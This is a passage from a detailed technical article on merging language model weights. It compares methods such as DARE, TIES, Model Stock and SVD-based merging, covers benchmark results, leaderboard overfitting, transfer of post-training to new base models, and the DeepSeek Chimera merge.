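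Experiments support this. In the fine-tuned models that Yu and colleagues studied, most changes were smaller than 0.002. After continued pretraining on a lot of new text, changes reached about 0.03, and DARE stopped working. Lan and colleagues applied DARE to the difference between the reasoning and direct versions of Qwen3, where the changes are also much larger than 0.002. Dropping only half of them left the models almost unable to produce language. The claim that fine-tuning changes are mostly redundant seems to hold for light fine-tuning of the kind common in 2023, but it shouldn't be assumed for models with long post-training.

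DARE can still work after heavy training. In *Merge and Conquer*, Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model, on about 3.5 billion tokens in each of four Iberian languages, then merged the resulting models with Llama 3.1's instruction-following version. Merging with DARE and TIES together gave an average of 63.2% on multiple-choice tests, close to the 63.6% from task arithmetic.

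Model Breadcrumbs removes both the smallest and the very largest changes in each layer, on the theory that the largest are outliers. This is nearly the opposite of the reasoning behind TIES. In one study, merges made this way almost completely lost the ability to translate into Galician and Catalan, although the Basque merge translated well. This is some evidence that the largest changes can be essential, but it comes from only a few merges.

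### Model Stock

Model Stock computes its own coefficient from the angle between the parents' task vectors. Jang, Yun and Han (2024) designed it for models fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds. The seed sets the order of the examples, among other things. They fine-tuned CLIP 50 times this way and found that all 50 models were almost exactly the same distance from their average, and that models closer to that average did better. A single model reached 79.7% on ImageNet, the average of two reached 80.2%, and the average of all 50 reached 80.6%.

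Model Stock tries to get close to the centre without training 50 models. The derivation is short. Suppose each task vector is a shared part m plus random noise, where the noise in each model is perpendicular to m and to the noise in the others. Suppose also that all the task vectors have the same length L, with an angle θ between any two. Then:

- Multiplying two different task vectors together (as a dot product) leaves only the shared part, so |m|² = L² cos θ.
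- The average of N task vectors has a squared length of L²(1 + (N − 1) cos θ)/N.
- The point closest to m on the line from the base to that average lies a fraction r of the way along, where r is the first quantity divided by the second.

This gives

r = N cos θ / (1 + (N − 1) cos θ), and W = r W_average + (1 − r) W_base.

If the task vectors point in almost the same direction, r is close to 1 and the result is close to the plain average. If they are perpendicular, r is zero and the result is the base model. Jang and colleagues compute r separately for each layer. Their method used two fine-tuned models and beat a model soup that drew on 48, with one twenty-fourth of the training.

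In the example, the angle between A and B is about 85 degrees, so r is 0.15. The merged weights are (0.54, −0.23, 0.10, 0.81), hardly different from the base. Model Stock resolves the conflict over weight 4 by discarding most of both changes, but it also discards the same share of the changes that didn't conflict.

Staying close to the base model is reasonable when the differences between parents are random noise. But if one parent learned to code and the other learned Japanese, the differences are the skills. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks are usually close to perpendicular. Model Stock's formula will therefore stay near the base in the cases where people most want to combine abilities. Hitit and colleagues tried Model Stock on language models with different training as a deliberate stress test, and the merged weights did stay very close to the base.

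### Methods that use singular vectors

The methods above mostly handle weights one at a time. Newer ones treat each layer's change as a whole matrix and apply singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into a sum of simple components. Each component responds to one direction in the layer's input and adds to one direction in its output, and its singular value gives its strength. Crisostomi reports that a few strong components carry most of a typical task vector, and that keeping 1/T of the data when merging T tasks preserved 99% of accuracy. Two parents interfere when their strong components use the same directions. Task singular vector merging therefore keeps each parent's strongest components, makes their directions perpendicular across parents, and adds them together. In tests on 8, 14 and 20 image tasks, this reduced measured interference and raised accuracy each time. The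 adjustment matters because decomposing each parent separately leaves overlaps between them, as *AdaRank* (2025) points out. *No Task Left Behind* (2025) describes a related method, KnOTS, which applies SVD to several LoRA adapters together.

These methods also help explain why the angle between whole task vectors is a poor guide. Two task vectors can be nearly perpendicular overall while their strongest components overlap a lot, according to earlier work discussed in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In this approach, there isn't really a separate conflict over weight 4 to settle. *Orthogonal Yet Coupled* (2026) describes another method, OrthoMerge, whose designers argue that ordinary addition can destroy the geometric structure of the pretrained weights.

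### Choosing the settings

The methods give quite different results from the same two parents:

| Method and settings | Merged weights | What happens to weight 4 (base 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal averaging | (0.80, −0.40, 0.08, 0.85) | The changes mostly cancel |
| SLERP, midpoint | (0.82, −0.41, 0.08, 0.87) | As in averaging, but slightly larger |
| Task arithmetic, c = 1 | (1.10, −0.60, 0.06, 0.90) | Gets the sum of both changes |
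| TIES, top half, c = 1 | (0.90, −0.60, 0.10, 1.10) | Gets B's change in full |
| DARE with addition, p = 0.5, c = 1, one draw | (1.30, −1.00, 0.00, 1.40) | Gets twice B's change, by chance |
| Model Stock | (0.54, −0.23, 0.10, 0.81) | Stays almost at the base value |

Part of this spread comes from the settings rather than the methods. In Yadav and colleagues' own tests on T5-base, fixing the coefficient at 1 instead of tuning it lowered TIES's score by 2.5 points. Leaving out trimming, the election or the selective average lowered it less, by 1.4 to 1.9 points each.

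The easiest option is to use default values. For task arithmetic, Ilharco and colleagues found that values of c from 0.3 to 0.5 were often close to the best, and Yadav and colleagues used the recommended value of 0.4. For TIES, Yadav and colleagues suggest keeping the largest 20% of changes and setting c to 1. The values of c aren't comparable between the two methods, because TIES averages the changes while task arithmetic adds them.

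A merging method's default settings can work well on one set of models and badly on another. When Yadav and colleagues merged eight small CLIP models, task arithmetic scored 60.4% with its default coefficient, below plain averaging at 65.8%, and 70.1% with a tuned one. TIES scored 72.4% with its default settings and 73.6% with tuned ones. But on seven language tasks with T5-base, TIES scored only 69.7% with its defaults, below default task arithmetic, and 73.9% after tuning.

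No default works everywhere, partly because the best value depends on the number of parents. With T5-large, the best coefficient for task arithmetic was 0.9 or 1 for most pairs of tasks, but 0.5 for all seven tasks together. This makes sense because adding more task vectors moves the model further from the base. Valero and colleagues found that values from 0.5 to just below 1 were usually safe for their language merges, and that models made by task arithmetic typically collapsed at 1.5 or above.

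The usual alternative to default settings is to tune the settings on held-out examples, known as a validation set. Building the candidate models takes little compute, so most of the compute goes to running them.

| Choice | Data needed | Merged models to test |
|---|---|---|
| Equal averaging, or any default setting | None | None |
| Model Stock's ratio | None | None |
| One shared coefficient from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.05 | Held-out examples | 21 |
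| TIES trimming level and coefficient, as Yadav and colleagues searched them | Held-out examples | 69 |
| Separate coefficients for three task vectors, in steps of 0.1 | Held-out examples | About 1,000 |
| Evolutionary search | Held-out examples | Thousands |

Giving each parent its own coefficient lets one count for more than another. Ilharco and colleagues tried this for an analogy with three task vectors. Accuracy was 0.7 points higher than with a shared coefficient, but the search took about a hundred times as many tests. With eight task vectors and 21 possible values for each coefficient, there would be about 38 billion combinations.

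Evolutionary search explores such large spaces without testing every recipe. It starts with a set of merging recipes, builds and tests a model from each, keeps the recipes that did best, and makes new ones by varying and combining them. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) uses this method to choose how much each parent contributes to each layer, which can mean dozens of settings for just two parents. The search needs no gradients, but it does need a test of what the user wants, because it selects whatever scores well.

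Testing time varies a lot. Yadav and colleagues could evaluate a merged T5 or CLIP model in less than two minutes, but their eleven-task language test took about an hour. At an hour per test, trying all 69 TIES settings one after another would take nearly three days. Reasoning models take even longer to test because they write long answers, and their scores also vary from run to run.

The coefficient can strongly affect these models' performance. As Lan and colleagues increased the reasoning model's share of their merges, accuracy on competition mathematics changed slowly at first, then rose sharply between shares of 0.6 and 0.7. They tested that range in steps of 0.01, repeating every test 20 times. For the 30-billion-weight models, most of the gain on the easiest of three competitions came between 0.60 and 0.63, but accuracy on the hardest began to improve significantly only at around 0.69.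 Tuning the merge on easy problems could therefore produce a share slightly too low for hard ones. The researchers list predicting the best share without such a search as an open problem.

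## How much capability does merging add?

People who say that a merge worked may be making any of three claims:

- The merged model keeps its parents' skills, so it codes about as well as the coding parent and handles Japanese about as well as the Japanese parent.
- The merged model beats the base model.
- The merged model beats every one of its parents. Researchers call this constructive interference.

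A merged model can have a higher average score than either parent and still lose to the better parent on every test. Suppose one parent scores 90 on coding and 40 on Japanese, the other scores 40 and 90, and the merged model scores 75 on both. The merged model averages 75 and each parent averages 65, but on each test the merged model scores 15 points below the better parent. The merge is a large gain for someone who needs a single model for both jobs, but someone who only writes code is better off with the coding parent.

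### Keeping the parents' skills

He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained their own parent models for *MergeBench*, so they knew what each one was good at. They started from eight models of 2 to 9 billion weights in Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2 families. Four were pretrained models, and four were the instruction-tuned versions, which the developers had already fine-tuned to follow requests. They fine-tuned five copies of each model, one each on instruction following, mathematics, multilingual understanding, coding and safety, then merged the five specialists. They divided the merged model's score on each subject by the specialist's score and averaged the five ratios.

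On this measure the merged models kept between 83.0% and 89.7% of the specialists' performance, depending on the method. Plain averaging kept 83.1%, and task arithmetic with a tuned coefficient kept 87.2%. A method that copies only each parent's largest changes into the base model kept 89.1%. The results varied more between base models than between methods. Averaging kept 57.0% with the pretrained 3-billion-weight Llama, while one variant of task arithmetic reached 106.5% with the instruction-tuned 9-billion-weight Gemma. That merged Gemma model may still have done worse than some of the five specialists, because a big improvement in one subject can make up for losses in others.

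He and colleagues write that merging consistently recovered over 90% with the larger pretrained models, but in their full results, seven of the nine method variants recovered between 78.7% and 84.8% with the pretrained 8-billion-weight Llama.

Merging also reduced the models' general ability. On tests of general knowledge, reading and translation, the merged models kept 85.7% to 91.7% of their base models' performance, except those built from the pretrained 9-billion-weight Gemma, which kept 59.7% to 81.9%. Training one model on all five subjects together, the usual alternative, generally gave better results on those subjects but often reduced general ability more.

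Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, tested much larger models. They used PaLM-2, a closed Google model, in sizes from 1 to 64 billion weights, both with and without instruction tuning. They fine-tuned each version on eight kinds of task, such as summarising articles, judging the sentiment of reviews and recognising paraphrases, then merged two, four, six or eight of the fine-tuned models. Using four merging methods and three random selections of tasks, they produced 384 merged models.

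The table gives their results for task arithmetic with all eight parents, starting from the instruction-tuned models. Scores on the trained tasks are percentages of the specialists' scores. Scores on new tasks, which no parent was trained on, are percentages of the base model's score.

| Model size | Trained tasks, merged | Trained tasks, joint training | New tasks, merged | New tasks, joint training |
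|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86% | 96% | 105% | 111% |
| 8 billion | 88% | 96% | 103% | 112% |
| 24 billion | 92% | 98% | 118% | 118% |
| 64 billion | 93% | 99% | 109% | 105% |

Larger models kept more of their parents' skills, and all of these merges beat the base model on new tasks. At 64 billion weights, the merged model also beat the jointly trained one on new tasks, but this happened in only one of the eight combinations of size and starting model. When the researchers started from the pretrained 64-billion-weight model instead, joint training reached 172% of the base model's score on new tasks and the best eight-parent merge reached 135%. Those merges also kept only 56% to 67% of the specialists' performance on the trained tasks.

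At the top of the range, with eight parents made from the instruction-tuned 64-billion-weight model, the choice of method stopped mattering. Plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE combined with TIES all kept 93%. Yadav and colleagues suggest that large models have so much spare capacity that methods for resolving conflicts add little. But He and colleagues point out that the tasks were fairly shallow and that outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the models are closed.

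### Merging public models at random

In both studies, the researchers trained parents for separate jobs from the same starting point, but most people who merge models have to use what others have published. Hitit and colleagues tested merges of such models, using twelve public fine-tuned versions each of Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion weights and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. These include models for Italian, finance, medicine and home automation, one that evaluates offers from the television programme *Shark Tank*, and several whose makers had removed their tendency to refuse requests.

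For each original model, the researchers drew 15 random sets of two, four, six, eight and ten checkpoints, and also merged all twelve. They scored the merged models on 16 standard tests covering subjects such as science, medicine and common sense. The table gives the average change in accuracy from the original model, in percentage points. TSV-Merge, the singular-vector method, makes the parents' strongest directions perpendicular. Iso-C gives all directions of the combined change the same strength, and subspace boosting strengthens only the weak ones.

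| Method | 2 parents | 4 parents | 8 parents | 12 parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.50 | +0.87 | +1.02 |
| Task arithmetic with subspace boosting | −4.52 | −2.55 | +0.43 | +1.07 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.17 | +0.13 |
| TIES with subspace boosting | +0.06 | +0.22 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −1.75 | −2.00 | −2.36 |
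| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.23 | −2.70 | −5.36 |

Task arithmetic was the only method that reliably improved on the original model, generally by less than one point. With six or more parents, every one of its merges beat the original. This evidence is weaker because the merges share many parents, and any two sets of ten models drawn from the same twelve have at least eight in common. Still, the individual checkpoints scored 1.1 points below the original on average and only a quarter of them beat it, so merging turned mostly worse models into a slightly better one.

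The largest gain on any single test was 13.07%, in physical reasoning, when the researchers used Iso-C to merge all twelve versions of the smallest Llama. But the merged model averaged 2.48 points below the original over the 16 tests, so the physical reasoning result alone would make a harmful merge look successful.

With Hitit and colleagues' diluted formula and coefficient of 0.1, TIES could barely change the model. They chose such a small coefficient because, when they merged all twelve checkpoints with coefficients from 0.1 to 1.9, accuracy fell steadily as the coefficient rose. A larger coefficient therefore wouldn't have helped TIES with twelve parents. But they didn't repeat the search for merges of two or four parents, where a larger value might have worked, so the small TIES gains in those columns are weak evidence against the method.

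Task arithmetic also made a smaller change here than its name suggests, because the software divided the sum of the task vectors by the number of parents. With a coefficient of 1, it simply averaged the models. The twelve task vectors were close to perpendicular, and the average of twelve perpendicular vectors of equal length is only 29% as long as each of them (1/√12). When the researchers turned the division off, accuracy dropped quickly as they raised the coefficient. A small step away from the original model worked in this study, whereas TSV-Merge and Iso-C took much larger steps and damaged the model.

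Whether these merges beat their best parent is less clear than the paper suggests. Hitit and colleagues report that the twelve-parent averages beat the best fine-tuned checkpoint for three of the four original models, by 0.82 to 1.72 points. For the fourth, the 8-billion-weight Llama, the average scored 0.58 points lower. But the checkpoints listed as best can't be the true best parents, because in the same results nine of the twelve Qwen3 4B checkpoints score higher than the one listed, as do eight of the twelve for Qwen3 8B and two for each Llama.

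According to the paper's other figures, each original model had at least two fine-tuned checkpoints that beat it, so a merge's lead over its best parent must be smaller than its lead over the original. For the three apparent successes, the lead over the best parent was therefore less than 0.9 points, and it may have been zero or negative.

The study also didn't measure whether the merged models kept most of their parents' special skills. None of the 16 tests involves controlling a house or judging a *Shark Tank* offer. In a separate experiment, the researchers merged three medical and three mathematical versions of Qwen3. The combined model did about as well in each subject as a merge of only that subject's three models, with some exceptions among the singular-vector methods at 4 billion weights. This is encouraging for combining clearly separate subjects, but the comparison was with other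 merges, so it doesn't show how much each merge had lost relative to its parents.

### Choosing parents and tuning the merge

In *Souper-Model*, Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues at Meta (2026) got better results by choosing parent models with different strengths. They worked mainly with the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model can call software tools correctly. Its categories include long conversations and requests for which no tool is relevant, and a model can do well in one category and badly in another.

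Their method first looks for categories in which models' scores are only weakly related. It then takes the best model in each category and tries different shares for the weighted average, in steps of 0.1. With three parents, there are only 36 combinations. The researchers also tested the method on mathematics in several languages and on long documents.

| Test and model size | Best parent | Average of all candidates | Average of chosen parents | Chosen parents, tuned shares |
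|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 70 billion | 78.56% | 68.33% | 78.40% | 80.68% |
| Tool calling, 8 billion | 72.37% | 69.80% | 74.01% | 76.50% |
| Multilingual mathematics, 7 billion | 50.9% | 47% | 47.8% | 51.7% |
| Long documents, 70 billion | 27.44% | 27.44% | 27.85% | 28.0% |

The tuned merges beat their best parent in all four cases, though by less than one point in two of them. Averaging all the candidates never beat the best parent, and with the 70-billion-weight tool-calling models it scored ten points lower. Choosing which parents to include recovered nearly all of that loss, and tuning their shares put the merge ahead. The winning 70-billion-weight merge gave a 20% share to the model with the lowest overall score of the four candidates, so a parent that does badly on average can still be useful.

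The final numbers are probably somewhat too high, because Maiti and colleagues chose both the parents and the shares using scores on the test itself. They say they intended to use separate validation questions, but the benchmarks didn't provide any. To check for overfitting, they ran the merged models on unrelated tests and found no significant decline. This is some evidence against general damage, but overfitting to one tool-calling test would show up on a different tool-calling test, not on a test of general knowledge. The best evidence of a real improvement is that the 8-billion-weight merge scored 38.9% on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, while its best parent scored 34.2%. The same merge scored below its best parent on instruction following and long documents.

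*Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* reports a much larger gain from combining two different skills. The researchers wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese, so they took one Japanese model and two English mathematics models, all fine-tuned from the 7-billion-weight Mistral. They tested the models on 250 Japanese word problems and counted an answer only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The Japanese model got 9.6% right, and the mathematics models got 18.4% and 30.0%.

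An evolutionary search tried 1,000 merging recipes and scored each on 1,069 other problems. The highest-scoring recipe produced a model that got 52.0% on the 250-problem test, 22 points more than its best parent. Chance could move a score on a test of this size by about three points either way, so the lead is clearly real. A larger model that combined layers from this merged model and the Japanese parent reached 55.2%. For comparison, GPT-3.5 got 50.4% and a Japanese model with 70 billion weights got 17.2%.

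Merging the same three parents without a search gave much worse results. With settings from a well-known guide to merging, TIES scored 4.4%, below all three parents, and DARE combined with TIES scored 35.2%. The search also beat fine-tuning each parent on the same 1,069 problems. The best fine-tuned parent scored 43.2%, and fine-tuning often damaged the model's general Japanese.

The 52.0% model averaged 70.5% on a set of nine general Japanese tests, up from 66.1% for the Japanese parent. About half of this increase came from a mathematics test. Scores on the other eight tests rose by about 2.5 points on average, a modest gain like those in the other studies.

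The search produced a 22-point gain because the Japanese model couldn't do the mathematics and the mathematics models were poor at Japanese. When no parent can do the whole task, a merged model can beat every parent by a wide margin even if it keeps only part of each skill. Beating a parent that is already good at the whole task is much harder, which is why the tool-calling merges gained only two to four points.

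### Why selection helps

These results differ from random merging partly because random sets often contain parents that contribute nothing to the test but still change the weights. In the Japanese mathematics experiment, accuracy was 50.0% with no irrelevant models in the search and 40.8% with eight, even though the search could give them little weight.

Equal averaging also dilutes each parent's changes, and a twelfth of a change is unlikely to carry over a skill. In the Japanese mathematics merge that scored 52.0%, the parents' coefficients added up to nearly 2, compared with 1 in an average. The search also kept a larger fraction of the Japanese parent's changes than of the others'. That parent came from a model trained on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text, and the researchers suspect that its larger changes were harder to thin out. The best 8-billion-weight tool-calling merge was also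 uneven, with 70% of the weight going to the strongest parent.

Experiments by He and colleagues give a cleaner estimate of the value of tuning, because they chose the coefficient on substitute tasks and kept the final tests separate. With the same parent models, tuned task arithmetic kept about four percentage points more of the specialists' performance than equal averaging did. With the instruction-tuned 3-billion-weight Llama, however, averaging did slightly better.

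Some public models don't combine well. He et al. cite earlier work in which merging Code Llama with Llama 2's chat version greatly reduced performance, although both come from Llama 2. Someone who tests candidate merges will notice the drop and leave out the model that combines poorly.

Evolutionary search can set separate coefficients for each layer, but the researchers saw no clear benefit when the search had only about a thousand problems to learn from. Their 52.0% model used only two numbers per parent, one for its strength and one for the fraction of its changes to keep. Sakana AI (2024), the Tokyo company behind the work, notes that the method is now part of mergekit, a popular open-source merging toolkit. This makes the search easier to run, but the user still has to find suitable parents and write a test that measures the desired skill.

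### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Choosing merges by test score can also produce gains that aren't real. This became a problem in 2024 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face ranked open-weight models by their scores on a fixed set of public tests. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* reports that merged models dominated the ranking by March, and that the community optimised most of its merges for the leaderboard's narrow range of tasks.

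Merging suited this competition because a person could make a new entry without a training run, submit it, and use the highest-scoring models as parents for the next round. Each round selected for luck as well as ability. Suppose 100 equally good models take a test of 1,000 questions, and each has a 70% chance of getting any question right. The typical error in a score is about 1.4 points, and the highest score will be about 3.6 points too high on average. Merges with the same parents make many of the same mistakes, so the real effect would be smaller, but it could easily be as large as the differences between models near the top of a ranking.

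Another problem arises when a parent model has memorised answers to test questions in its training data, because its score then overstates its ability. A merged model can inherit part of that memory, and so can any later model merged from it. The people making these merges may never have seen the test questions, and if the parent's training data is secret, they can't easily check whether it contains them.

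The Japanese mathematics project had a similar problem. The researchers first guided their search with translated problems from the training section of GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems. The search didn't work well because the mathematics parent models had already trained on those problems, so the scores were a poor measure of how well a merge could solve new ones. The researchers switched to translated problems from the test section, excluding the 250 they used for the final score.

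Hitit and colleagues drew the parent models at random, which gives a rough idea of how much merging adds without this kind of selection. On tests associated with the same leaderboard, their merges of two models were on average no better than the original with task arithmetic, and only 0.1 points better with TIES. Skilful choice of parents is a real advantage and must explain part of the difference between these results and the leaderboard's. But a high position was weak evidence that a merged model was better than its parents at anything outside the tests.

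### Larger and newer models

All of these results come from models well behind the current open-weight frontier. The largest were PaLM-2, with 64 billion weights, and versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion. Hitit and colleagues used the newer Qwen3, but only models with up to 8 billion weights. Even the September 2026 version of Souper-Model uses only models derived from Llama 3.

Merging could work better or worse at the frontier. Larger and better-trained base models merged more easily in experiments by He and colleagues and by Yadav and colleagues. But current models go through much longer post-training, and merging methods that assume small weight changes can fail when the changes are large. Large models also cost more to fine-tune, so there may be fewer good parent models to choose from.

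Some developers find merging useful for their own large models. He and colleagues note that Meta averaged versions of Llama 3 trained with different settings, and that Cohere merged separately trained specialists to make Command A. According to Hitit and colleagues, Command A kept much of the specialists' performance on their own subjects but didn't surpass it. Unlike most outsiders, these companies controlled how the original models were trained and knew exactly what each one was for.

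To advance the open-weight frontier, a merge would have to beat the best open model on a broad range of tasks. The 22-point gain in Japanese mathematics doesn't meet that standard, because a stronger general model, GPT-4, could already do both halves of the task and scored 78.8% on the same test. The broadest test of general improvement, by Hitit and colleagues, found a gain of about one point over the original model, and it is doubtful whether even that merge beat its best parent. This is far less than several months of progress. But a well-chosen merge can be much more useful than the general averages suggest for a group that needs an unusual combination of skills and can't afford to train for it.

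## How far does merging reuse fine-tuning that others paid for?

A group that can't afford to train a model can still use training that someone else did. Turning a base model into a good assistant takes example answers, human judgements and a lot of computing, and a task vector stores the result. If the developer has published both the base model and the fine-tuned one, anyone can subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights to get the task vector, then add it to a third model. With 8 billion weights, that takes about 16 billion subtractions and additions, which a laptop can finish in minutes.

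Reusing fine-tuning that others paid for looks like free-riding. If it always worked, only one developer would have to pay for each skill. Researchers usually judge the result by comparing it with a model trained for the same purpose. As with any merge, the result should also beat the models people could already download.

### Moving post-training to another base model

Post-training is everything a developer does after pretraining to make a model useful, including fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning. Moving it to a different base takes one line of arithmetic:

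W_new = W_other base + (W_post-trained − W_base).

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, used this formula to make chatbots in languages other than English. They continued pretraining Meta's 13-billion-weight Llama 2 on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, then added the "chat vector", the difference between Meta's own chat model and its base. GPT-4 gave the model's answers to 80 questions an average score of 7.03 out of 10. Fine-tuning the same Chinese model on about 80,000 example answers instead gave 6.13. With another Chinese version of Llama 2, fine-tuning scored higher than the chat vector (7.58 against 7.07). Doing both scored higher than either alone, with 7.37 for the first model and 7.86 for the second.

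Adding the chat vector sometimes made a model answer in English, as Meta's chat model does. The second Chinese model answered only 65% of the 80 questions in Chinese, and 21% of a set of safety questions. Halving the vector fixed the language problem but cut the score from 7.07 to 4.61. A task vector contains everything that changed during fine-tuning, and scaling it by a single coefficient can't separate the wanted changes from the rest.

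The comparison also makes the chat vector look slightly better than it should. Meta had used reinforcement learning from human feedback, but Huang and colleagues had no access to the data, so they couldn't train a Chinese model the same way. They instead compared the chat vector with a much simpler kind of fine-tuning, and they had no human graders.

In *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing*, Cao, Wu and colleagues at Meta (2025) applied the same arithmetic to a new version of a base model, adding the weight changes from Llama 3's post-training to the Llama 3.1 base model. The 70-billion-weight version averaged 75.9% over twelve tests, about 95% of the 80.1% that Llama 3.1 Instruct scored after its own post-training. The largest gap was in competition mathematics, where the transferred model scored 49.8% and Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 66.2%. The method needed little tuning, since most scores peaked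 when the added changes were multiplied by about 1 and changed slowly around that value.

However, the old Llama 3 Instruct, which anyone could already download, averages 76.2% on the same twelve tests, so moving its post-training to a newer base gained nothing on average. The merged model reached 95% of the new model's score mostly because the old model was already at that level. With 8 billion weights, the move raised the average from 58.9% to 59.9%, while Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 66.3%. A newer base may still have advantages that these tests don't measure.

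Cao and colleagues also give a formula that predicts the resulting model's score by adding the difference between the two base models' scores to the old assistant's score. They report that it explains over 99% of the variation across more than 500 measurements, though much of that variation is probably due to some tests being harder than others. In the 70-billion-weight experiment, the formula predicts 60.6% on one test of tool use, but the model scored 82.9%.

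Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, moved post-training between the same two versions of Llama in both directions, using the 8-billion-weight models. Their scores for competition mathematics show where the improvement came from:

| Base model | With Llama 3 post-training | With Llama 3.1 post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 28.8% | 44.7% |
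| Llama 3.1 | 29.9% | 50.3% |

The new post-training adds 16 to 20 points on either base. The new base adds one point with the old post-training and about six with the new. This is good evidence that a task vector transfers the benefit of fine-tuning that someone else paid for. People who depend on an old base model, perhaps because they have adapted it to their language, can get most of the improvement in mathematics through weight arithmetic. But someone who has only a new base and an old task vector gets roughly the old model's ability.

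### Adding a language or new knowledge

Transfer is more useful when the new base has learned information that no existing assistant has. Cao and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 3.1 on a document about an unfamiliar subject, then added the weight changes from Llama 3.1's own post-training. The merged model answered 76.7% of 60 questions about the document correctly, while the ordinary Llama 3.1 Instruct answered none correctly. The 70-billion-weight model kept nearly all of its other abilities, but the 8-billion-weight model lost about nine points on a coding test and eleven on a test of tool use.

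When a medical fine-tune was moved from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, its average score on six medical subjects fell from 93.0% to 89.8%, but its instruction-following score rose from 52.3% to 75.4%. That would be a good trade for some users.

The merges for Iberian languages by Valero and colleagues are the best test of whether merging could help a small language community. Llama 3.1 Instruct averaged 49.3% on their Basque tests. Averaging its weights with those of a Basque base model raised the score to 58.4%, and task arithmetic raised it to 61.5%. A model trained on Basque text and instructions together scored 61.8%. Plain averaging recovered 73% of the gain from joint training, and task arithmetic recovered nearly all of it.

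Valero and colleagues still had to train the Basque base models for the merge, using a cluster of 128 Nvidia A100 chips. But they didn't have to collect instructions in Basque, and they have to teach a base model Basque only once. They can then merge it with each new assistant that someone makes from the same original base.

The merged models varied widely in their ability to follow instructions. In Basque, averaging left Llama's score almost unchanged at 40.0%. Task arithmetic raised it to 50.7%, above the jointly trained model's 46.8%. In Galician, task arithmetic lowered the score from 58.7% to 35.0%. A community using this method would have to test several merges in its own language before relying on one.

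The next table compares several transfers with both alternatives. In each row, 100% is the score of the model trained for the purpose.

| Transfer | Transferred model | Assistant already available |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat vector into a Traditional Chinese base, 7 billion weights | 104% | 83% |
| Llama 3 post-training into Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 90% | 89% |
| Llama 3 post-training into Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 95% | 95% |
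| Basque into Llama 3.1 Instruct, by averaging | 95% | 80% |
| Basque into Llama 3.1 Instruct, by task arithmetic | Almost 100% | 80% |

Transfers that added a language clearly beat the models people could already download, but those that only updated the base barely did. Lin and colleagues got a similar result when they fine-tuned Llama 3 Instruct in Turkish, Malagasy and Sinhala and moved the changes to Llama 3.1 Instruct. The transfer raised Llama 3.1's Turkish score from 27.7% to 43.2%, which only matched their fine-tuned Llama 3 model. Malagasy scored 1.5 points above the better of the two existing models, and Sinhala 0.7 points below.

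### The Chimera models

The largest well-documented merge of this kind combined two models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. DeepSeek-V3-0324 answers directly, while DeepSeek-R1 writes out long reasoning first. Both have 671 billion weights and come from the same earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues at the German company TNG Technology Consulting wanted R1's reasoning without its long answers (*Assembly of Experts*, 2025).

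DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In most of its layers, a router sends each token to 8 of 256 parallel sub-networks, called routed experts, and a shared expert processes every token, so only 37 billion weights are active for any one token. Klagges and colleagues used this structure to choose which parts to take from each parent.

The model's weights are stored in 91,991 blocks, or tensors. The method starts from V3-0324 and goes through them one by one:

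1. Check whether the tensor belongs to the group chosen for merging. The researchers tried merging all tensors and merging only the routed experts.
2. Measure how much the parents differ in that tensor. If the difference is below a threshold, keep V3-0324's version.
3. Otherwise, replace it with a weighted average, λ × R1 + (1 − λ) × V3-0324, where λ is R1's share.

Each merge's score was the average of its results on AIME-2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations. All the merged models still worked. Scores generally improved smoothly as R1's share rose, but answer length rose steeply around equal shares.

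The format of the answers changed even more suddenly. R1 puts its reasoning between two tags, which V3-0324 doesn't use. The researchers started every answer with the opening tag and counted how often the model later wrote the closing tag. Merges with an R1 share of 0.504 or more usually wrote it, and those with a smaller share generally did not. A tiny change in the weights can therefore determine whether a model usually writes the closing tag, with little effect on its general ability.

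The threshold experiments suggested that R1's reasoning ability was mainly in its routed experts. With equal shares, the merge could keep V3-0324's attention layers and most of its shared experts without losing much. Scores began to fall only when the threshold also excluded many of R1's routed experts. The researchers therefore combined all the routed experts from R1 with everything else, including the router, from V3-0324. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera, scored about as well as R1 on the two tests and used about 40% fewer output tokens.

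TNG Technology Consulting reports building its Chimera model in less than an hour of CPU time (*New research paper on the "Assembly of Experts" for TNG's Chimera model*, 2025). Testing the model took far more hardware, because running a model this size needed a cluster of eight high-end accelerators.

The evidence for "R1-level" performance is thin because one AIME problem is worth more than three percentage points and two tests can't cover everything R1 does well. The researchers added a coding test but still describe the set as not fully comprehensive. The reduction in output is more convincing because it is so large. It also matters commercially because each output token costs money to generate.

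Merging isn't necessarily the best way to shorten a model's answers. Klagges and colleagues cite an experiment by the developers of Kimi, another Chinese model, in which training with a penalty for long answers saved more tokens than merging did.

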